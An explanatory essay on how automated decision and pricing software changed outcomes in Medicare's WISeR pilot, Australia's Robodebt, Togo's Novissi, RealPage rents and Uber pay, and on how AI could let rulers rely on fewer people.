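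In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. In Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, it covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. The health-policy research group KFF estimates that the pilot will affect 207,500 patients in its first year, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

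Six private companies, mostly technology firms, review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. A doctor can ask for approval first or give the treatment and send in the claim. In the second case, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Medicare's regular contractors still issue the formal approval or refusal, but they have to follow the company's decision. GAO therefore concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies.

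The companies earn money by refusing requests. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company that refuses a request can receive a share of what Medicare would typically have spent on the treatment in that region. CMS adjusts the payment for the company's accuracy and speed, and pays nothing if the doctor or patient gets the refusal overturned.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a treatment costs $1,000 and the company's share is 10 per cent. The company earns nothing if it approves the request and $100 if it refuses and the refusal stands. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, found that a poor quality score reduces payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. A company with a poor score would still earn at least $90 for a wrongful refusal unless somebody challenged it successfully, so the payment rule protects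 patients whose doctors persist much better than patients who give up.

CMS has several safeguards against this. A qualified clinician must review every refusal, so the software can't formally refuse anyone by itself. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician at the company. The company pays for every review but is paid only once per patient for a given service, which gives it a reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS also audits decisions and can expel a company that makes too many mistakes. Expulsion would cost a company far more than a 10 per cent deduction, so the safeguards depend heavily on whether CMS is willing to expel companies.

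In Washington, Virtix Health told providers on 1 June that they were exempt from the reviews for a year if it had approved at least 80 per cent of their requests on average, according to its *WISeR Model*.

### Refusals, delays and CMS's own warnings

In Texas, PYMNTS reports, about 62 per cent of requests were approved on first submission, and 84 per cent after physicians at Cohere Health, the reviewing company, had looked at them. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 92 per cent of requests in full or in part in 2024. The pilot therefore refused requests more often than these private plans, which were already notorious for refusals. But it targets services that CMS thinks doctors overuse, so a higher refusal rate is partly to be expected.

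According to a status report in EFF's records, two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, refused more requests than it approved. These are totals of requests rather than patients, and some patients will have received treatment after their doctors tried again.

Waiting times rose sharply, at least in Washington State. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, reports that the University of Washington's hospitals were waiting 15 to 20 days on average for an answer, though CMS expects one within three. In a survey of 16 hospitals in the state, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. Cantwell opposes the pilot, and hospitals lose income when Medicare won't pay, so both had reasons to publicise the worst results. But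 CMS's internal records also describe long delays, including one request that went unanswered for 83 days.

Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman in Washington, needed an injection for severe back pain. Virtix refused it on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first application. He couldn't drive or leave the house while he waited, but he could walk again after the injection. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned on arriving at the clinic that he now needed approval. Both men eventually got the treatment, so statistics on refusals would leave out most of what the pilot did to them.

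CMS noticed the trouble early and wrote to four of the six companies between January and March, in letters that Hanson describes. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. CMS had learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix that it had received multiple complaints from providers, and cited blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline for opening its website to doctors, and CMS threatened to withhold the company's pay. Health Care Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS also ordered Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its slow reviews.

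Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and insisted that its clinical reviews had been unaffected.

CMS defends the pilot on medical as well as financial grounds. *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* points out that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection, and that some doctors bill Medicare for expensive treatments that may not help the patient. The pilot doesn't change Medicare's coverage rules and excludes emergencies, and CMS wants the companies to approve requests automatically wherever possible. This is a reasonable case for checking some treatments in advance, but it doesn't explain why the companies should earn more by refusing them.

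GAO rejected the suggestion that unchanged rules mean unchanged results. It reasoned that companies with new technology and a financial interest in refusals might decide the same claims differently from contractors who earn the same either way. The argument that AI control would make no difference leaves out this possibility when it compares only the aims and rules of two rulers.

### How much care patients lost, and what AI contributed

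The first study of the results appeared in October 2026. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country, measuring the first six months of the pilot against a 2024–2025 baseline. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that patients received 15 per cent fewer back injections, and about 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted services, than would be expected from trends elsewhere. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, so the pilot very probably caused the drop.

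Doctors gave about 21 per cent fewer injections than they normally would have in the first three months, and 9 per cent fewer in the next three. The other services hardly recovered. They were down 21 per cent at first and still down 18 per cent in the next three months.

The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing treatments were necessary. In Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Hannah Neprash, the study's lead author, calls this the key question. The pilot saved public money and spared patients some risk if most of the missing injections were useless, but it left thousands of people in pain if most were like Edgerly's. Her co-author Michael Barnett, a physician, thinks doctors may be adapting quickly, in which case the lasting result could be more paperwork and little change in who gets care.

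The study measured the effect of the whole pilot, not of AI alone. CMS also introduced a requirement to seek approval before treatment (prior authorisation), paid companies for refusals and rushed the launch. Any of these could have reduced treatment without AI. Private insurers used prior authorisation to hold down spending long before they had modern AI, so human reviewers without AI would probably have caused some of the drop.

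Many of the delays had little to do with the review of medical files. PYMNTS reports that Arizona doctors got approval but then weren't paid, because Medicare required a tracking number that often arrived days later. The backlog that CMS complained about in New Jersey consisted of unsent letters. Too few staff may have made the delays worse, and Washington hospitals had to add staff to handle the requests, but the companies mostly blamed the rushed start. The drop in injections faded, which is also consistent with early faults, although doctors were learning how to fill in the requests at the same time.

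According to EFF, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the Ohio launch that it would approve every request until its system was fully working. Ohio doctors still complained that patients were waiting for weeks, which suggests that delays can harm patients even when a company plans to approve every request.

The payment rule gave companies a motive to refuse valid requests, but nobody has shown that they acted on it. Virtix's high refusal rate is suspicious, though it could also reflect missing documents or many weak requests. CMS could find out by paying some companies a flat fee per review and comparing their decisions with the others'.

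The Texas figures give the best indication of what the software might do without people. Out of 100 requests, 38 were not approved at first, and physicians then approved 22 of those. If Texas had treated everything short of immediate approval as a refusal, it would have refused more than twice as many requests. This comparison probably overstates how many refusals the physicians prevented, because the software may send them unclear cases as well as those it would refuse. But it does suggest that requiring human review helped patients considerably.

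Outsiders can't say much more because they don't have the data. Think Global Health asked two of the companies about WISeR for its article *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, and both referred the questions to CMS. According to DelBene's office, CMS still hadn't released comprehensive data by June. EFF says little is known about the companies' AI systems.

AI's most important effect may be to make checking claims cheaper. Checking every claim for a service by hand takes a lot of labour, and lower costs make it tempting to check more. EFF found a 2025 planning document that lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions to the WISeR pilot. But mass review was possible before WISeR, so it can't all be attributed to AI. Medicare Advantage plans made about 1.8 prior authorisation decisions per member in 2023, compared with 0.01 in traditional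 Medicare.

Members of Congress have tried twice to stop the WISeR pilot. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted against it, even though Republicans controlled the committee and a Republican administration had created the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). The committee's spending bill then stalled, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a repeal. In early December 2026 the pilot is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. Elected politicians therefore still have the power to end the pilot, whatever authority CMS has given the companies.

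### Robodebt

Much simpler software did far more obvious harm in Australia. Between 2015 and 2019, the country's welfare agency used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to claim back benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme used no modern AI, and its central mistake was a calculation that a person could do on paper.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave earnings for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided the total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. This method is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but badly inaccurate for students, casual workers and anyone else who works for only part of the year.

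Suppose a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and then works for 13 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each. Under simplified rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight. She claims the benefit only while she is out of work and reports everything correctly.

| | Each fortnight out of work | Each fortnight in work |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$0 | A$2,000 |
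| What the software assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit the software thought she was due | A$50 | None claimed |

The software calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no job. It therefore bills her for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

The agency told people to check the figures and correct any errors. This meant finding payslips that might be several years old, sometimes from an employer that had closed. If someone didn't reply or couldn't find the documents, the agency used the average. It had the legal power to ask employers for the records itself, but that would have taken staff time, which the scheme was supposed to save.

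Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, but at its height the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. At the old rate, the agency would have needed more than 21 years to reach the 433,000 people it wrongly pursued using averaged income. Staff would also have caught many of the errors, because they often asked employers for the missing details.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way didn't comply with the law. By early 2017 benefit recipients were collecting their stories in an online campaign called Not My Debt, and journalists were reporting them. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The agency kept relying on averages alone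 until November 2019, when the government was about to concede a case in the Federal Court.

In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of that court approved a settlement and said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,100 each. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, nearly A$2,000 each. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation and legal costs, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

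Robodebt is good evidence for the claim in the deployment reply that indifferent rulers do more harm with better tools. The same kind of government, with the same power to recover debts, had done much less damage when people had to examine each case, although a government that had put the same effort into hiring debt collectors would have done some harm too. Defenders of the no-difference claim could also cite Robodebt as proof, and they are right that human ministers and officials were to blame under the present system. Ministers wanted savings, and officials went ahead despite legal advice.

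### Checking for errors in food assistance

American state governments now have a strong financial reason to automate checks on food assistance. The federal government used to pay the full cost of benefits under SNAP, the main food assistance programme, formerly called food stamps. A 2025 law that also cut food assistance will require most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more to pay between 5 and 15 per cent of that cost, starting in the 2028 financial year. A state with $1 billion in benefits and an error rate above 10 per cent could owe $150 million a year. In 2026 some states turned to AI to check case files for mistakes.

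The error rate counts both underpayments and overpayments, so accurate software could help some families. But the rate leaves out eligible families whom the state wrongly turns away, because the government measures those mistakes separately and doesn't base the new charges on them. A state could therefore lower its rate by fixing payment errors, or by demanding so much proof that families with irregular earnings drop out. If an agency tunes its software only to lower the rate, that goal would not favor fixing errors over making families drop out. The charges haven't begun, so it is too early to know which method states will rely on.

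### Finding poor people in Togo

In 2020 the government of Togo, in West Africa, used machine learning to extend its emergency cash programme to people who would otherwise have received nothing from it. The programme, Novissi, sent money to people's mobile phones during the Covid-19 pandemic. At first it mainly helped informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, whom the government could identify from the occupations listed in the voter register. The government then wanted to reach poor villagers, but it had no national register of incomes, and the pandemic made it impractical for officials to go door to door.

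Researchers helped Novissi choose recipients in two stages. They used satellite images and survey data to find the country's 100 poorest districts. They then interviewed thousands of people by phone about what they consumed, and used the answers to train a model to estimate poverty from phone records, including how often people made calls and used mobile money. Novissi paid people in those districts whom the model estimated to be living on less than about $1.25 a day. With funding from the charity GiveDirectly, it sent nearly 140,000 people roughly $13 to $16 a month for five months.

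In a 2022 paper in Nature, Emily Aiken and colleagues measured the model's accuracy. The model wrongly left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the government's other realistic option, which was to choose recipients by where they lived. If choosing by area had missed 60 out of 100 poor people, for instance, the model would have missed between 47 and 58. The model left out 9 to 35 per cent more of the people who should have qualified than selection from a complete register of household incomes would have, but Togo had no such register.

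In the researchers' test of the rural programme, the model missed about half of the people it was supposed to find, and it couldn't help anyone without a phone. Yet its mistakes did less damage than Robodebt's, which left Australians facing demands for thousands of dollars. A villager whom the model overlooked was no poorer than before. In a later randomised study, the researchers found that the payments improved recipients' food security and mental health.

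The same model could also have taken aid away. If Togo had already been paying everyone in the 100 districts, and a new finance minister had used the phone records to decide whom to drop, about half of the poorest people might have lost their money. The different result would have come from the minister's aim and people's existing payments.

### How far outcomes moved from the earlier baseline

All three of the completed deployments or first assessments show a measurable change from what went before, in different directions.

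| Case | Earlier baseline | Measured change | Direction for the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISeR, first six months | Few of these services needed advance approval | 15% fewer back injections and about 20% fewer other targeted services than expected | Less care and longer waits; the value of the lost care is unknown |
| Robodebt, 2015 to 2019 | Staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year | Unlawful claims against about 433,000 people | Large losses, with refunds years later |
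| Novissi's rural expansion, 2020 to 2021 | No payments from the programme for most rural poor people | Nearly 140,000 people paid | Gain |

None of these programmes affected most of the population. Robodebt's 433,000 victims were less than 2 per cent of Australians, and WISeR covers 13 services in six states. Even if every figure in the table is right, most people could have noticed no change in their own lives. The programmes' reach was limited by the choices of the organisations that deployed the software, not by the software itself. For the people it did reach, the changes were much too large to fit the claim that a new way of deciding makes little difference.

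The cases are also a biased sample. Journalists and courts investigate disasters, and researchers like to publish successes, so a system that made the same decisions as the staff it replaced would attract little attention. There may be many such systems, which would mean that automation often leaves decisions unchanged. That is compatible with the deployment reply, which requires only that organisations can change outcomes greatly when they want to or are careless.

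The amount of harm had little to do with how advanced the technology was. Robodebt did the most damage using simple division, while Togo's much more advanced model helped people even though it missed half of those it was meant to reach. More capable AI could have spotted that a woman with no job in March hadn't earned A$1,000 in a fortnight that month, but only if the agency had given it her payslips and wanted to find such errors. The Australian government already had lawyers who could explain the mistake, and it ignored them for about five years.

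## How pricing and pay software shifts money between people and firms

Robodebt and WISeR sent people letters about their cases, and people could challenge what the letters said. Private companies also use software to set rents, fares and pay, which can cost people money without anyone refusing them anything. A tenant sees a higher rent on the renewal form, and a driver sees a lower offer for the next trip.

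### How RealPage recommends a rent

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest American seller of software that recommends rents to landlords. Its main products are YieldStar and a newer version called AI Revenue Management. In 2017 it bought its biggest competitor, Lease Rent Options. By 2023 landlords were using these products for about 4.2 million flats, or roughly a tenth of rented homes in American metropolitan areas, according to company figures cited in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026).

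According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords supplied RealPage's YieldStar and AI Revenue Management programs with rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers, tenants' answers to those offers, and occupancy forecasts. Landlords don't normally publish any of this. A landlord can find a competitor's asking rents on its website, but RealPage also had the rents that the competitor's tenants had agreed to pay.

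In AI Revenue Management, one model estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat in a particular building, and others estimate how likely current tenants are to renew. The software combines these estimates with other information to forecast supply and demand in the building. RealPage has said it also uses pooled rent data to estimate how strongly tenants react to a change in rent, and therefore how large the change should be. Rules called guardrails can override the result, and the Justice Department alleged that the guardrails tended to push rents up.

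The property manager then sees a recommended rent and can accept or review it. Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 per cent of recommendations.

### Two landlords and one recommendation

A landlord who raises the rent alone risks losing tenants to other buildings. If every building raises its rent, tenants have fewer cheap places to go. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a 1 per cent rise in one building's rent reduces demand for its flats by about 3.3 per cent, while the same rise across all the apartment buildings in their data would reduce demand by only 1.3 per cent. Software that advises many landlords could use either estimate, and the second leads to higher rents.

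Suppose two landlords each own 100 identical flats and can charge $2,000 or $2,100 a month per flat. Each occupied flat costs its owner $1,000 a month in repairs, management and other expenses. The figures are invented, but the tenants react to rent about as strongly as Calder-Wang and Kim estimate.

| Rents | Occupied flats | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2,000 | 96 each | $96,000 each |
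| A charges $2,100 and B charges $2,000 | A has 80, B has 100 | A makes $88,000, B makes $100,000 |
| Both charge $2,100 | 90 each | $99,000 each |

If the landlords compete, the rent stays at $2,000, because either would lose $8,000 a month by raising it alone. But if both accept a recommendation to charge $2,100, each makes an extra $3,000. They don't have to talk to each other, or even know that they use the same software.

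The number of empty flats rises from 8 to 20, so 12 households have to live somewhere else. The other 180 households pay an extra $18,000 a month in total. The landlords gain only $6,000, because they lose $12,000 in profit on the 12 newly empty flats.

Either landlord could do better by going back to $2,000 while the other kept charging $2,100. So the higher rent lasts only if both keep following the software, and people don't always do that. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which pairs of competing sellers could let an algorithm set their prices. When both sellers did, they consistently charged the monopoly price. But many sellers didn't use the algorithm, and average prices were higher among pairs who had no algorithm available. Landlords seem to stick with the software more than the sellers in the experiment did, since about 96.5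 per cent of RealPage's customers renewed in 2019.

Nobody outside the company knows whether its software was designed to maximise landlords' combined profit. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that a learning algorithm could arrive at rents that do this without being designed to, or that a badly built model could recommend high rents because it underestimates how many tenants would leave. They also cite the economist Joseph Harrington's objection that a software company has a reason to recommend competitive prices, because high prices could put off new customers.

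### How much rents rose

Calder-Wang and Kim have the best estimate of how pricing software affects rents. They collected records of which software each management company used and matched these with rents and vacancies in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They then looked for signs that companies using the same software were acting together.

In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same pricing product, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Strong demand for housing would also raise rents, but it should leave fewer flats empty. The number of nearby buildings using the other main product had no clear effect.

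These comparisons can't rule out differences in landlords' costs, so the researchers also modelled how renters in ten cities choose where to live. They tested whether rents were more consistent with each landlord maximising its own profit or with landlords maximising the combined profit of everyone using the same software. Combined profit fitted better for both main products before RealPage bought its competitor. After the purchase, the test was inconclusive about whether all of RealPage's customers were fully coordinated.

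The difference between the two models implies that coordination raised the rent of each affected flat by an average of $25 a month in 2019, or $300 a year. Full coordination among all of RealPage's customers would have raised it by $53 a month. Calder-Wang and Kim put the national cost at $1.5 billion a year, but their monthly total of $105 million comes to about $1.26 billion a year.

The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination, and its estimate was higher. UC Berkeley I School's *How Algorithmic Collusion in Rent Pricing Works* gives that estimate as $3.8 billion in 2023, or more than $800 a year for an affected flat. The White House economists took their figures for tenants' reactions from an earlier draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, which the researchers have since revised (technical appendix,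 CEA 2024). The $25 estimate is therefore a better guide, although it leaves out any rent increases by landlords who didn't use the software but followed their neighbours' prices.

Good evidence shows that the software had raised rents by 2019, but how much and why are much less certain. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) note in a preliminary paper, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, that pooling information can change prices even when nobody colludes. According to a PYMNTS article, landlords gain less from coordination when their buildings are nearly full, because a full building can't take a competitor's tenants. This could explain why the estimate is so small. The data also end before RealPage launched AI Revenue Management in 2020.

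### RealPage's defence

RealPage's supporters say its software helps landlords respond to the market, including when demand falls. The landlord trade group AAMD makes this case in *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*. An empty flat earns nothing, so the software recommends a lower rent when flats stay empty for longer.

Calder-Wang and Kim's evidence supports this. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used the software cut rents further than similar landlords who didn't, and filled more of their flats. This helped tenants when many were short of money. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, landlords who used it charged more than similar landlords who didn't, and left more flats empty. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in Seattle the software lowered its users' rents overall in 2009 and raised them in 2019, when far more landlords had it.

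The company also says that landlords are free to change or ignore its recommendations. RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes its product as advice and argues that the constitutional right to free speech protects it.

### The court cases and the law in late 2026

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six large landlords to the case. It accused them of illegally sharing confidential data and using RealPage's software to align rents. It also accused RealPage of trying to monopolise the market for such software.

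RealPage settled in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). With narrow exceptions, RealPage can no longer use other landlords' confidential data when it calculates a rent. It can still train its models on such data if it's at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a current lease. Limits on how far the software can raise or lower a rent must be the same in both directions. An outside monitor will check the company's compliance for three years.

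RealPage paid no damages in that settlement and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. His objection is serious because two landlords who follow the same recommendation can end up with the outcome in the last row of the table whether the data are public or secret. But the ban should make it harder for the software to predict how tenants in a competitor's building will behave.

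Renters did get some money from a separate case against RealPage and about 50 large owners and managers, in which the court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That is about three and a half months of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate for 2019.

American courts normally treat a plain agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the judge in the renters' case declined to apply this rule because the landlords had started using the software at different times, hadn't communicated directly and hadn't handed over all their decisions. The judge chose a looser test, under which a court weighs a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. Shared software is convenient for landlords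 because they don't have to meet or promise each other anything, but this also makes it harder for tenants to win in court.

New York went further and banned landlords from using such software to set rents. The law took effect in December 2025, but a federal judge has since blocked part of it. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge thought RealPage "marginally" likely to win its free-speech argument. New York is trying to get the ruling reversed. Several cities, including Philadelphia and Seattle, also have bans, according to techyes' *New York bans AI-enabled rent price fixing*. Some states are still suing RealPage. As of early December 2026, whether a landlord may follow a program's advice on rent depends on where the building is and which data the program uses.

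### What happened to Uber drivers' pay

Uber used to charge British passengers by the time and distance of each trip, and kept a fixed share of the fare, first 20 per cent and later 25 per cent. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

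For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used records from 258 drivers to check what had changed. British data protection law lets people demand the records a company holds about them, and the drivers shared theirs with the researchers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Adjusted for inflation, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, a drop of 14 per cent. These figures count the time drivers spend waiting for a trip, and don't deduct fuel, insurance or repairs. Of the 114 drivers with records for the full two years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

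Uber prefers to count only the time a driver spends carrying a passenger or driving to one. On that measure, hourly pay fell by 3 per cent, from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the loss came from longer unpaid waits. Drivers blamed the waits on Uber recruiting new drivers, which costs the company little because it doesn't pay drivers to wait.

In response to reports that it sometimes kept as much as 47 per cent of a fare, Uber said its share, averaged over a week, had been stable for years. Binns and colleagues' data partly support this claim, because Uber's average share was still 25 per cent. But the median rose to 29 per cent, and Uber tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, which can raise its income even when the average share stays the same.

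Suppose a driver completes one trip for £10 and another for £30. At a flat 25 per cent, Uber keeps £10 in total. If it instead takes 10 per cent of the £10 fare and 40 per cent of the £30 fare, the average of the two shares is still 25 per cent, but Uber keeps £13 and the driver gets £3 less. In the real data, from 2020 to early 2022, Uber kept £8.47, before its other costs, for each hour a driver spent on trips. After the change, it kept £11.70.

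Experienced drivers also lost some of the value of knowing which trips paid well. The researchers trained a statistical model on trips from one year and used it to predict pay in the next. It predicted pay well for 2022 but failed completely for 2023. It worked again for 2024 once it had data from 2023, so drivers may be able to relearn the pattern if Uber doesn't change the algorithm.

The study can't show how much of the fall in pay dynamic pricing caused. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time, and drivers unhappy with Uber may have been more likely to volunteer their data. The algorithm is clearly responsible for the new way of dividing fares, but the longer waits could have other causes. Binns and colleagues note that a new pay algorithm at Shipt, an American delivery company, also affected some workers very differently from others.

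### The European Union's Platform Work Directive

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 to give them more power over the companies that run the apps. If the facts show that a company directs and controls someone's work, the law will presume that the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Employees generally have rights that the self-employed lack, such as a minimum wage and sick pay.

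The directive will also give workers the right to get information about automated systems, have a human review important decisions, and challenge decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Binns and colleagues needed two years of work with drivers to find out how a company calculates pay. These rights would make that easier, but a company could explain its algorithm fully and still pay badly.

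Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Workers in the other 23 generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until their own country has passed a law. The directive won't help the drivers in the Uber study, because Britain has left the EU.

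### What the software added to old forms of power

As the no-difference claim holds, these practices began before software. Landlords could always charge more for a flat in a good location, and some phoned competitors to ask about their rents. Uber raised its share from 20 to 25 per cent while it still used a simple formula. An extra $25 a month is small compared with the rest of the rent, and abolishing the software wouldn't create homes for the people who lack one.

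But the software meant that hundreds of Seattle landlords, each too small to influence the city's rents alone, could raise them by taking the same advice. Ownership of apartment buildings is widely spread. On a standard measure of market concentration, the owners in each of the ten cities that Calder-Wang and Kim studied score below 80 out of 10,000, and the Justice Department considers a market highly concentrated above 1,800. When concentration is measured by use of pricing software instead of ownership, Seattle scores nearly 3,000.

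Pricing software also replaced habits that had sometimes benefited tenants. Many property managers used to try to keep their buildings full as a rule of thumb, which could mean charging less than tenants would have paid. They may simply have had no better way to choose a rent. Duvenaud has remarked that people survive bad governments because those governments are incompetent. Similarly, though on a much smaller scale, some tenants paid less because their landlords were bad at setting prices.

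Uber's software made it practical to divide every fare differently across millions of trips, whereas a human dispatcher could have haggled over only a few. Most of the drivers whom Binns and colleagues could follow through the change ended up worse off, although the same company was in charge throughout. This is only a rough test of the no-difference claim, because passenger demand and the size of Uber's workforce were also changing.

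Most people have felt little of this so far, because nine in ten American rented homes were outside RealPage's system. But the effect on each flat grew as more landlords joined. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $14 a month to the rent on each flat in 2009, when 6.5 per cent of the buildings in their ten cities used the software, and $25 in 2019, when about a quarter did. Each landlord who joins leaves tenants with one fewer independent competitor to rent from when their rent goes up.

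## How AI could let a few people hold power without wide cooperation

According to the deployment reply, the largest change would be that AI could do the work of the soldiers, police officers, officials and informers whom rulers have always needed. Workers and taxpayers have some power over a government because it wants their money, while soldiers and police have power because it can't force anybody to obey without them. A landlord who follows pricing software depends on people in the same way, because he still needs a court and a bailiff to evict a tenant who won't pay, and the bailiff can refuse.

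### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Watching a population used to take an enormous staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. That was roughly one employee or informer for every 60 people, and any of them could leave a name out of a report.

Refusal matters most when a ruler wants to use force. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB security service, tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev and stop his reforms. On paper they commanded almost every armed unit in the country. They sent tanks into Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, defied them from the parliament building while thousands stood guard outside. Officers of the KGB's special forces refused to join the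 planned assault on the building, and some tank crews went over to Yeltsin. The coup collapsed on its third day. Refusal wasn't the only cause, since the plotters were also hesitant and disorganised, but they probably hesitated partly because they didn't know who would obey.

Refusing orders doesn't always stop a ruler. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and found other commanders, whose soldiers killed at least several hundred people. A ruler who can replace people faster than they refuse will get his way, and AI could provide an almost unlimited supply of replacements.

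A ruler wouldn't have to replace everyone with AI. A ruler who needs 200,000 people and has $2 billion a year to spend on their loyalty can pay each of them $10,000. If software does most of the work and he needs only 2,000, he can pay each of them $1 million and choose them from among his friends and relatives. One of those 2,000 might still overthrow him, since they would know how much he depended on them, but the rest of the population would have little say in whether he stayed in power.

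AI can take over some of these jobs much more easily than others.

| Role | How people in it have refused | What AI can do in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Informer | Reporting nothing, or warning the target | Recognise faces and read messages |
| Official | Delaying, leaking or resigning | Settle many routine cases |
| Police officer | Looking away, or staying in the barracks | Pick a suspect out of a crowd, but not make the arrest |
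| Soldier | Refusing to fire, or changing sides | Help to choose targets and steer drones, but not occupy a city |

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI surveillance works comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues used a database of news reports to find 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of unrest between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with about 28,000 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

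Local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest. They had bought only slightly more than usual just before it, which suggests they were reacting to the unrest. It is harder to tell whether the purchases prevented protests. Police buy more AI where there is more unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused the unrest.

Beraja and colleagues got round this problem by using the weather, which the police can't control. Rain or thunder can affect whether people gather, especially when protests are taking place elsewhere in the country. The researchers used 18 weather measurements to predict when each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, was likely to have unrest. They then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial-recognition AI.

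An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) in the police's stock of AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. For example, weather that would otherwise have produced eight extra incidents would produce six. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was half or more. Cameras without the AI had no detectable effect.

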